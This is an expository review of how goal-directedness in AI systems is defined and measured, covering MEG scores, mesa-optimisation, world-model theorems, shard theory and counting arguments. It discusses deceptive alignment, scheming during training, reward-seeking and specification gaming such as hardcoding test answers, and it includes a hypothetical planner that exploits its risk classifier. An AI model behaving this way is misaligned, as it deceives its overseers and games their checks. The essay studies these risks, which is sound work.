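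But the list of devices also contains a program that plans routes to the window, and this program predicts whatever the agent description predicts. The agent description can therefore gain only a limited advantage, however much behaviour the observer sees. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. Everything may then start to look like an agent, because the agent description is not penalised for its planning. Their remedy is to double the penalty for the length of a goal. None of these adjustments is based on facts about the observed system.

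The same issue arises in a real network trained on CoinRun. "Move right" is as easy to state as a rule as it is to state as a goal. Any advantage of the goal description comes from the rest of the behaviour, because a rule would also have to specify when to jump and how to get past each enemy.

### Measuring the advantage over chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two categories with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it optimises a particular utility function than by guessing at random. A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes.

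A system might optimise something well or badly, so the method uses a whole family of predictions. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, it takes the most random policy that achieves exactly that average. This is the policy with the highest entropy, and it builds in no assumption beyond the level of success. When there is only one decision to make, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

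exp(β × expected utility of the action).

The number β represents competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The score of a policy π for a utility function *U* uses whichever member π′ of this family predicts π best:

MEG(π, *U*) = max over π′ of E[ Σ (log π′(action) − log(1/*n*)) ]

The sum is over the decisions, *n* is the number of options at each one, and E is the average over what π actually does.

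In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because β can be negative and such consistent avoidance is unlikely to be an accident.

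Doubling every utility or adding a constant doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for anything the system can't influence. However, it compares the goal-based explanation only with random guessing. The parcel robot's eight moves are the only shortest path to the window, so they get the maximum score of 8 × ln 4, about 11.1. The wall-follower gets the same score because it makes the same moves.

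So far, this assumes that the observer has a particular utility function in mind. An observer without one can choose variables that the goal might depend on, such as the system's position, and take the highest score over a class of utility functions of those variables.

The two versions of the measure can give different results, as MacDermott and colleagues found in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured the optimal policy at each size. Its score for the known reward fell, because reaching a larger region is easier and so is weaker evidence of optimisation. Its score with the utility function unknown stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares described it well. The goal that best describes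 a policy can thus be narrower than the one it was optimised for, even when the policy does exactly what its designers wanted.

The measure can't reliably separate ends from means either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the later outcome. So a high score for an intermediate state is weak evidence that the system values that state for its own sake.

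The score also depends on which variables one measures. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by measuring outcomes that exclude the actions. The score depends on the situations in which one measures it as well, so the window and the stand get identical scores on the parcel robot's training floor.

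Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead how a policy like this one might have arisen. One procedure picks a policy completely at random. Another picks a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Their score is the ratio of the probabilities that the two procedures give to the policy:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

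A third procedure, which can replace either of the other two, rewards only a few states or transitions, because a policy that does well under such sparse rewards probably has to look further ahead. Computing the probabilities directly is too hard, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two of the procedures. If the classifier assigns probability *p* to a policy having come from the more goal-directed procedure, the policy's score is *p*/(1 − *p*).

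In small artificial environments with ten states, the most useful clue was how often the policy chose actions that left it where it was, which policies optimised for some reward did less often. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with feedback on either every word fragment or only a few. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their internal activity, and it generalised with some noise to copies trained on a second set of mathematics problems. This is much weaker evidence about goals, because detecting how dense a model's training feedback was does not show that the model pursues anything. The score also doesn't show which goal a policy has, so it could not by itself distinguish a policy that pursues the coin from one that pursues the end of the level.

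### The eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to do so only show how well a formal model fits a system. The paper makes this argument against both behavioural measures like MEG and attempts to read goals from a network's internal states.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples to MEG involve goals that behaviour can't affect. If the maze contains no cheese, nothing the mouse does changes whether it gets cheese. If both directions lead into a black hole, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole will do so whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in such cases, provided that the observer models them correctly. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But zero seems right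 as a measure of how much evidence of goal-directedness the behaviour provides, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

It is harder to decide how specific the goal should be. The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might be to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. One can always add another condition to a goal, and the observed behaviour may fit both versions. For example, "reach the window" and "reach cell (9,5)" describe the same trips by the parcel robot as long as nobody moves the window.

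Experiments could answer many of these questions. Replacing the cheese with another piece would show whether the mouse was pursuing that particular piece, just as moving the coin showed that CoinRun agents were mostly not pursuing the coin. But no finite series of experiments excludes every more finely specified goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measure has to start from some list of candidate goals.

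Their next objection concerns systems that respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, what one should do depends on what the other will do, and the standard diagrams for a single decision-maker don't allow for this. Game-theoretic models do, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits where the measures can be used, but it doesn't show that a goal description is wrong where it does apply.

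They argue against internal measures using an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two classification tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights, and these did no better than chance, probably because many different sets of weights can do the same job. This is a good reason to expect no universal signature of a goal in raw weights, but it is weaker evidence that networks encode no goals. The networks sorted points into classes and did not act on an environment. Their weights also determine which task they perform, since running a network on examples reveals its task.

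The verdict still depends on the observer's assumptions. For the same eight-move trip, the posteriors range from 0.997 down to 0.12. But the verdict isn't arbitrary, because once an observer has stated the lists and the weights, anybody can calculate the posterior and check it. Two observers who get 0.997 and 0.58 can trace their disagreement to one entry in the device list. They can also agree on an experiment, such as opening a gap at (5,1), that would bring their answers together.

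*Real Patterns* defends this middle position. It asks the reader to imagine transmitting a frame of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the dots form black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is much shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that were there all along but that people miss. He contrasts this with the philosopher Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it.

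By this standard, "it goes to the window" describes a real pattern in the robot's trips, because it is shorter than a list of every move on every floor. "Step towards the window" may also describe a real pattern in some of those trips. The standard allows several patterns in the same data, so it doesn't always pick out one true goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goal-directedness measures can be useful tools if their users state the assumptions, so the two sides are fairly close in practice.

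Some philosophers want a stricter standard. Millhouse (2021) proposes asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of the pattern. If the system is a good instance, a short program should be able to interpret it that way. An interpretation that needed a separate explanation for each of the robot's movements would fail, even if it fit all of them.

Behavioural experiments can't distinguish between two descriptions that agree about everything a system would ever do. Suppose a second robot follows a list of rules and behaves exactly like the window planner on every possible floor. If a goal is the best description of behaviour, both robots have the same goal, because the goal is a shorter and therefore better description of each than the list of rules. Anyone who thinks that only the planner really has a goal is making a claim about something other than behaviour,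 and would have to look inside the robots to test it.

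## A goal as a mechanism inside the network

The best reason to look inside a system is that its workings determine what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Two robots that behave alike on every possible floor are an unusual case. Normally an engineer sees a robot on a few floors and has to guess about the rest. The wall-follower and the window planner behave alike until the only gap is at row 1, but an engineer who read their programs could have predicted the difference.

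On this view, a system has a goal in the full sense if it contains a representation of an outcome and a process that selects actions by how well they would bring about that outcome. The window planner meets both conditions because it stores a target and searches its map for a path there. The wall-follower also uses the window's position, but it fails the second condition because it never compares the results of different moves.

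### Training that produces an optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, worked out what it would mean for training to produce such a system. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because only its designer did any searching. By this standard, AlphaGo's policy network is not an optimiser when it picks moves without searching ahead, although Orseau and colleagues would describe it as an agent.

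Training searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If it finds a network that also performs a search, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they translate as "below". The mesa-optimiser is the network itself running a search algorithm, not a second agent inside it.

Each optimiser has its own objective. Programmers specify the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search uses to score its options, and nobody specifies it. In one hypothetical example, a network is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, and the difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors.

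Training selects networks by their output, so evidence in the training records about what is rewarded can have no effect on the goal a network learns. Suppose that pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the light. The records show that the reward comes from the lamp, because it arrives when the lamp lights and not when the button is pressed. But a network whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp press equally often and earn the same reward, so the timing doesn't affect which of them training produces.

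### Varied tasks and compact solutions

Hubinger and colleagues give two main arguments that training could favour a network that searches. The first starts from the variety of situations the network has to handle. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can supply *P* bits in total for *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can add *x* bits of search of its own in each situation costs *f*(*x*). Training spreads the remainder over all *N* situations, so each of them gets

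(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

To see how this behaves, let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². These numbers are arbitrary, and only the trend matters.

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search, in bits | Total bits per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing to the network's performance when there are ten kinds of situation, but it accounts for all of it when there are a thousand, because training can no longer prepare the network for each kind separately.

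Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most questionable is that situations have no useful policy in common. Real situations do, and a few shared rules can cover many of them, as the wall-follower's rules cover many floors. Variety therefore makes memorising less likely, but it doesn't necessarily lead to search.

The second argument is that search is compact. A method for finding a way through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a large one. If training tends towards simple solutions, it might settle on the method even when it uses only one maze. However, agents in the games described earlier tend to memorise sequences of actions when they train on a layout that never changes, so compactness alone is probably not enough to produce search in networks like these.

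Other conditions also affect whether a network learns to search. Large networks and networks with memory have more room for a search algorithm. A penalty on computing time makes one less likely, because search takes time at every decision. Hand-written search, such as the tree search in the best chess and Go programs of the time, reduces the need for learned search. A task that requires predicting people may favour learned search, because people plan, and a network that can model their planning might reuse the same machinery to choose its own actions.

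The most serious obstacle to a network learning to run its own search is what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Training improves a network in small steps, but a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they offered theoretical considerations rather than trained examples.

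### Keeping an aim and finding new means

If training did produce a mesa-optimiser, its goal should carry over to new settings better than a list of learned responses would. Once training ends, the base objective no longer influences the network, which computes each action by searching for plans that meet its own objective. When the surroundings change, the predicted consequences of its actions change too, so the search returns a different plan for the same outcome.

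A goal mechanism inside the network would explain why an agent could stay skilful and still pursue the wrong goal. The wrong goal could also lead to actions that never occurred in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the floor is the easiest source of dust, so the robot cleans well. Later it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Another robot, whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor, scatters the dust and sweeps again. An extreme possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser models the base objective and serves it only as a means to a different objective.

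A stable objective doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, because a system's plan also depends on its beliefs. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It stops cleaning when it learns that this is false. To an observer, this would look like a change of goal, although only the belief has changed.

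The objective also has to apply to things that were not in the network's training data. A planner that seeks windows but recognises them by their brightness might head for a lamp. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### What evolution selected for and what people want

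Biological evolution is the standard example of an optimiser that produced optimisers. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms that pass on more copies of their genes. Plants do this by following inherited rules, without trying to achieve anything. Humans plan how to get things like food, company and sex. These used to go together with passing on genes, but some people now decide not to have children.

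The analogy shows that, at least once, a process that selected only for results produced creatures that search for ways to reach goals of their own, which differ from what they were selected for. It also suggests why selection might favor proxy goals. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than avoiding pain. Early humans also had no way to discover DNA, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn description of what it was, while a desire for food could refer to things they saw and tasted.

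This last reason is weaker for a network that can observe the intended goal. But the coin in CoinRun was visible, and trained agents still ran past it.

Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy with evolution to survive intense scrutiny. They argue that evolution favours compact designs, such as a general ability to search, because it shapes a brain only through DNA. Training sets a network's parameters directly, so it lacks this pressure towards compactness. If they are right about compactness, evolution was more likely to produce optimisers than current training is.

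Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related argument that AI training will repeat what happened with the human brain. On this argument, evolution built a much faster learner, whose abilities then far outgrew anything evolution had put there. Pope objects that the two processes work differently. In evolution, what an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies, and each generation changes the species' inherited traits only slightly. His argument is mainly about sudden gains in ability, but the difference also matters for goals. Evolution could influence what people want only through genes that affect how they develop and learn, while training adjusts the same parameters that produce a network's behaviour.

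Critics also argue that fitness is not one fixed target, because which genes spread depends on the surroundings and on what other organisms do. Defenders reply that agents trained against each other face a moving target too. Although people use contraception, many still want children and look after their relatives, so one could read the human case as weak evidence that aims carry over fairly well. Human evolution is also a single case, so it can't establish how often training would produce a planner with the wrong goal.

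### What competence requires a system to know

A planner has to predict where its actions would lead, so it needs a model of its surroundings. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that any agent competent across a wide enough range of situations or goals needs such a model, however the agent was built.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider changing situations. An agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on facts about the environment. A causal model records which facts influence which others, and how strongly. A shift is an outside change that fixes a fact at some value or alters its value by a rule, possibly at random. The theorem has three main assumptions:

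- The agent's decision does not affect the facts on which its utility depends.
- The best decision is not the same in every possible environment.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred and decides well after every shift of this kind, without further training.

For almost all such tasks, the best decisions under each of these shifts together determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the utility. If the agent's expected utility can fall short of the maximum by up to δ, its decisions still determine an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The result also covers agents that handle shifts without knowing what has changed, since this is harder than handling known shifts.

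The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose a doctor prescribes a drug exactly when the chance of a disease is above 50%. An experimenter who doesn't know the disease's usual rate *p* can work it out by asking what the doctor would do if a random share *q* of patients were certain to have the disease and the rest were as before, for different values of *q*. The chance of disease is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. If the doctor switches to prescribing at *q* = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5, so *p* is 0.2. The experimenter can then repeat the questions for patients who have all had some other treatment, and if the doctor switches at a different value of *q*, that treatment affects the disease.

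The first assumption excludes most robots, which change their surroundings when they act. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to such cases.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. The agent receives a goal as an input, sees the complete state of the environment, and chooses actions without randomness. The environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

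Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when *n* is 101, and about 0.0075 when *n* is 10,001. Together, the estimates for all states and actions form what Richens and colleagues call a world model. The term can also refer to video generators and learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

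In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the parcel robot works on a slippery floor, where one particular step succeeds with probability 0.8. The experimenter sets a goal that the robot can meet either by moving left first and then succeeding at most *r* times in 100 tries at that step, or by moving right first and then succeeding more than *r* times. The robot can't affect the number of successes, so it should pick the likelier alternative. A perfect robot moves right for every *r* up to 79 and left from 80 onwards, so the experimenter can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.8.

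Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes they don't, but the recovered model's average error was still low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

They also prove that an agent needs no such model if it only ever has to reach its goal in the next step. The agent then only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

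These assumptions are demanding, and the agents in the earlier experiments don't meet them. A CoinRun agent receives no goal as an input, and it no longer reliably collects the reward when somebody moves the coin. Neither theorem implies that the agent has a model that includes the coin.

### A world model is not yet a goal

An agent can satisfy either theorem without having a lasting goal of its own. In the 2025 theorem, the experimenter supplies the goals, and the same model works for all of them. Richens and Everitt likewise prove that a complete causal model is enough to find the best decisions for any utility that depends on the model's variables.

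Two systems can therefore have the same model but aim at different things. In Friedl and colleagues' code-checking example, a program that reports bugs and one that predicts the engineer's verdict could have the same model of the code and the engineer.

The theorems also leave open whether an agent uses its model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They prove only that the policy contains the model's information. A huge table of the best action for every goal and history would contain it too, since anyone could calculate the model's probabilities from the table.

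*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. In the proof, an optimal agent can make one informed choice at the start and then move at random until the required events have happened. It has to know which of two goals is more likely, but it never has to plan a route, so an agent can have a world model without planning. Cifuentes notes that this strategy works because the agent has unlimited time, and that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow.

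### Changing the target

This view makes a distinctive prediction about interventions. If a system searches for ways to reach one stored outcome, changing that outcome should redirect its behaviour everywhere. If an engineer changed the window planner's target to (9,1), the planner would take shortest paths to that cell with no loss of skill, even on floors it had never encountered. Changing its map would alter its routes but not its destination.

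The view that a goal is the best description of behaviour makes no such prediction. A robot that followed a separate list of rules for each floor could fit the same description, but the engineer would have to rewrite its rules floor by floor. Habits tied to particular situations would also have to change one at a time.

A successful edit could still be misleading, because falsifying the wall-follower's signal for the window's position would send it somewhere else even though it doesn't plan. Stronger evidence would be an edited robot that reached its new target by unfamiliar routes, including ones that first led away from the target. Richens and colleagues cite early evidence of planning inside networks that nobody designed to plan, and similar editing experiments could test whether a single target directs that planning.

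A failed search for a target would be harder to interpret. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that nobody had a general and precise definition of an optimiser, and that one would be hard to recognise because networks are difficult to read. A network could also spread its representation of an outcome over so many parameters that an experimenter would find no single place to change it.

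## Habits tied to situations instead of goals

A search for a single target inside a network could also fail because the network doesn't have one. On a third view, training builds up many responses, each tied to particular circumstances, and "the goal" is a pattern observers notice in the combined behavior. The parcel robot's wall-follower works this way. Someone who knows its rules can't predict its behavior any better by assuming it wants to reach the window, and that assumption suggests a wrong prediction when the only gap is at row 1.

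The best argument for this view is that training rewards actions in particular situations, so each response only has to work where the policy uses it, and the responses need not share an aim. The view also fits the inconsistent behaviour seen in real failures. Some CoinRun agents that ran past the coin were still slightly drawn to it, and the agents that kept collecting shields on an empty board picked up some apples too. To attribute a single goal to these agents, we have to treat such behaviour as error or make the goal more complicated, but we would expect it from a collection of habits.

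### Reward as reinforcement

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the "optimization target" of the agents it trains, although textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward. In his account, reward acts on the policy from outside, by making certain actions more likely in certain situations. He first described this as strengthening the computations that had led to the reward, and later added that an update can do more than strengthen existing computations.

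In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot is processing images of trash, so training strengthens responses such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Even if the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it has no particular reason to press it, because none of the decisions that earned reward were about the button. If the robot has come to care about clearing away trash, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

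Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. Some training algorithms provably converge on the policy that collects the most reward, which is one reason to expect such agents. But the proofs assume that learning takes every action's consequences into account, including actions no sensible agent would try. For example, a person does not travel across the world for a drug she has never taken, however rewarding it would be.

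Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for reward itself. For example, if a policy is rewarded for reaching doors and every door in training is red, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things.

His argument mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly. An agent that predicts the reward of each possible action and searches for the highest would be a reward optimiser by design. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum user notes that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms this applies to. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which guide an agent's actions, from success metrics, which guide its learning. Reward can therefore be the success metric without ever becoming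 a target state.

In 2025 Turner withdrew part of his case. He had reasoned that agents have no concept of reward early in training, so other motives would form first. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

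When a model writes a test's expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem, Turner calls this specification gaming, not reward-seeking. Some critics reply that models cheat this way because they optimise reward. The cheating can't settle the dispute, because it both passes the test and earns the reward. An experimenter would need to make the model choose between passing the test and earning the reward.

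### Values as bids for action

Turner and Quintin Pope extended this account of reward to human values in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In their theory, values are influences on decisions, called shards, that form through past rewards and become active in particular contexts. For example, when a person tells a joke and a friend smiles, the smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time, such events form a "friendship" shard.

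*Shard Theory*, an overview, treats the neocortex as a network that starts out random and learns from rewards that older parts of the brain supply. It suggests viewing all intelligent systems trained by deep learning the same way.

When several shards are active, each makes a person more likely to choose certain plans. A shard that formed around drinking juice, for example, favours plans that the person expects to lead to juice. A shard can use a model of the world to judge a plan, so it can be more than a reflex. Unlike the account of a single inner goal, shard theory describes several competing influences, and which ones are active depends on the situation.

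Two simple influences are enough to produce behaviour like that of the CoinRun agents. Suppose one favours moving right in every situation, and the other favours moving towards a coin whenever a coin is visible. Each level takes 40 decisions, and the coin is visible for the last 10. After each success, training adds 0.001 to each influence's strength for every decision in which that influence favoured the action taken.

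Because the coin always lies to the right in training, the two influences never disagree. After 100 successes the rightward influence has a strength of 40 × 100 × 0.001 = 4, and the coin influence has a strength of 10 × 100 × 0.001 = 1. Now let the agent pass a coin on a ledge above it. If *r* and *c* are the two strengths, and the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of the bid for it, then it goes for the coin with probability

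*eᶜ* / (*eᶜ* + *eʳ*).

| Situation | Bid for right | Bid for the ledge | Chance of going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on the ledge | 4 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Coin on the ledge, but invisible | 4 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Coin on the ledge, after its influence has grown to 7 | 4 | 7 | 95.3% |

The agent usually runs past the coin, but like the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues, it misses a visible coin less often than an invisible one. It never compares "reach the end" with "get the coin".

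The last row suggests why moving the coin in only 2% of training levels could make such a difference. Common algorithms scale each update by how much better or worse the result was than expected. Once the agent succeeds on nearly every ordinary level, those levels hardly change it. When it happens to climb to the coin in one of the rare levels where the coin was moved, the result is better than expected, so the update strengthens the coin's influence a good deal.

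This example shows only that habits could explain the result. Its numbers are invented, and a different set would produce an agent that collects coins everywhere. One defender of shard theory concedes that many different arrangements of shards could arise, each given the right history of rewards, so the theory rules out few values or actions unless one knows that history. Critics also say the theory mostly renames the common assumption that networks are collections of heuristics, and neglects the more interesting question of how heuristics combine into something more goal-directed. One proponent later wrote that he had burned out before getting past the basics and had not confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems.

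### Against goals as inner parts

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against what they call goal realism, the idea that a goal is a separate part of a system that explains the rest of its behaviour. In the clearest form of goal realism, a system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, as the parcel robot's window planner does. They defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many heuristics that depend on context, which people may or may not find it convenient to summarise as a goal.

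They argue first that a goal slot is inefficient. An engine that can pursue any goal has to keep information that its current goal doesn't need, and it can't take shortcuts that work for only one task. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. This argument is good for agents with one job but weaker for agents that have to carry out many different instructions, since they need some way to change what they pursue.

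Belrose and Pope also argue that a score used inside a system need not be the system's goal. A hospital planning system might generate *N* plans with a language model, estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit with a trained classifier, and pick the plan with the lowest estimate. As *N* grows, the chosen plans exploit the classifier's mistakes. One might have staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope think the system would be unlikely to blackmail managers into cancelling surgery, because the classifier was trained on ordinary plans and doesn't assign especially low risk to plans that involve blackmail.

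The example shows that searching harder for a high score need not lead to clever pursuit of what the score was supposed to measure. It is a weaker argument against inner objectives in general. The planner is still an optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, and its objective is the classifier's estimate, including any mistakes in it. Someone who knew this objective could predict the useless cleaning, which would be hard to predict from the planner's ordinary behaviour.

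Belrose and Pope's third argument uses an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where most small black dots are flies, snapping at dots feeds a frog as well as snapping at flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope take it as a reason to doubt that the frog has such a precise aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope think the same is true of training.

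That is reassuring only while the situations stay familiar. If somebody fills the pond with floating black pellets, it matters a great deal whether the frog snaps in response to colour, movement or smell, even if it has no precise goal. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that nobody yet knows which learned patterns take over outside the training distribution, and they consider this a major open question. Belrose later clarified that they had not meant to deny that goals describe some AIs well. This brings their position close to Dennett's, though they add that the behaviour comes first and the goal is a summary of it.

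### Counting the possible goals

A counting argument can make goal misgeneralisation seem almost inevitable. Many goals would lead to good behaviour in training and few of them are intended, so training will probably produce an unintended one. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument of this kind for scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other aim later. On this argument, a schemer could have almost any aim, while an AI that values good behaviour for its own sake needs a fairly specific one.

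Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit every example is

19,999^99,999,008.

Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems, yet networks trained on the task do generalise. Networks can also represent functions that generalise badly. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced classifiers with almost perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5% test accuracy.

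Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat all the options as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The question has no single answer because "random" doesn't specify how to choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if one picks the midpoint at random from anywhere in the disc.

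Evan Hubinger and others replied that one should count parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. It might still predict that few of the likely networks have the intended goal. But once a count gives some options more weight than others, its result depends mostly on the weighting, so the dispute is about which goals the inductive bias of training favours.

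The CoinRun results show that counting the rules that fit the training data does little to predict which one an agent will learn. Countless strange rules fit the training levels, both when the coin never moved and when it moved in 2% of them, but the agents learned something simple in each case. That supports a bias towards simple rules, though a simple rule can still be the wrong one, and here a small change in the data determined whether the agents learned what the designers wanted.

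Steven Byrnes objects that an AI that understood its training and planned ahead could behave well as a means to almost any goal, so its good behaviour would rule out very few goals. He does not think the CoinRun agents could do this. His argument applies only to an AI that plans towards a lasting goal, and Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce one.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives counting arguments more credit than Belrose and Pope do, but treats them as only weak evidence when they ignore how training works. In the comments, its author points out that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produced legs without much difficulty. The number of possible goals is therefore a reason to ask what would make training favour the intended one, but we can't calculate a probability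 of failure from it.

### The wrapper-mind debate

A "wrapper-mind" is an agent whose skills all serve one fixed, overriding goal. In an online debate between AI researchers, a defender of the idea argued that agents trained in enough different settings would come to resemble wrapper-minds.

The defender imagines an agent that has played so many games that it usually wins unfamiliar ones. When it starts a new game, it explores, builds a model of the rules and then has to decide what to aim for. A memorised list of aims would cover only familiar games, so the agent must have some general idea of winning and use it to work out what to do. On this argument, success in many settings pushes an agent to unify its responses around what the settings have in common.

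Another part of the argument concerns learning. Suppose the agent has a general ability to invent strategies. When it uses this ability to win races, it earns reward, and training strengthens both the ability and the habit of using it for racing. When it uses the ability to drive in artistic circles, training strengthens neither the ability nor the habit of using it that way. After many runs, the agent would be very good at inventing strategies but would use them almost only to win.

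The critic in the debate replied that a collection of shards could do all of this. If a new game contains armed players in red and blue, memories of similar games could prompt the agent to try shooting at the other team. If winning instead means standing still for 30 seconds, a general idea of winning would not help, and either kind of agent would have to find this out by trying things. A general ability to invent strategies doesn't need to contain the final goal, because it can take any subgoal as an input. For example, an agent that has decided to build a fast boat gains little by continuing to think about the race.

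Animals are the critic's best example. An animal that learned it could clone itself would probably not care, because it wants food and safety and has no overall aim of spreading its genes. An agent with that aim would clone itself at once.

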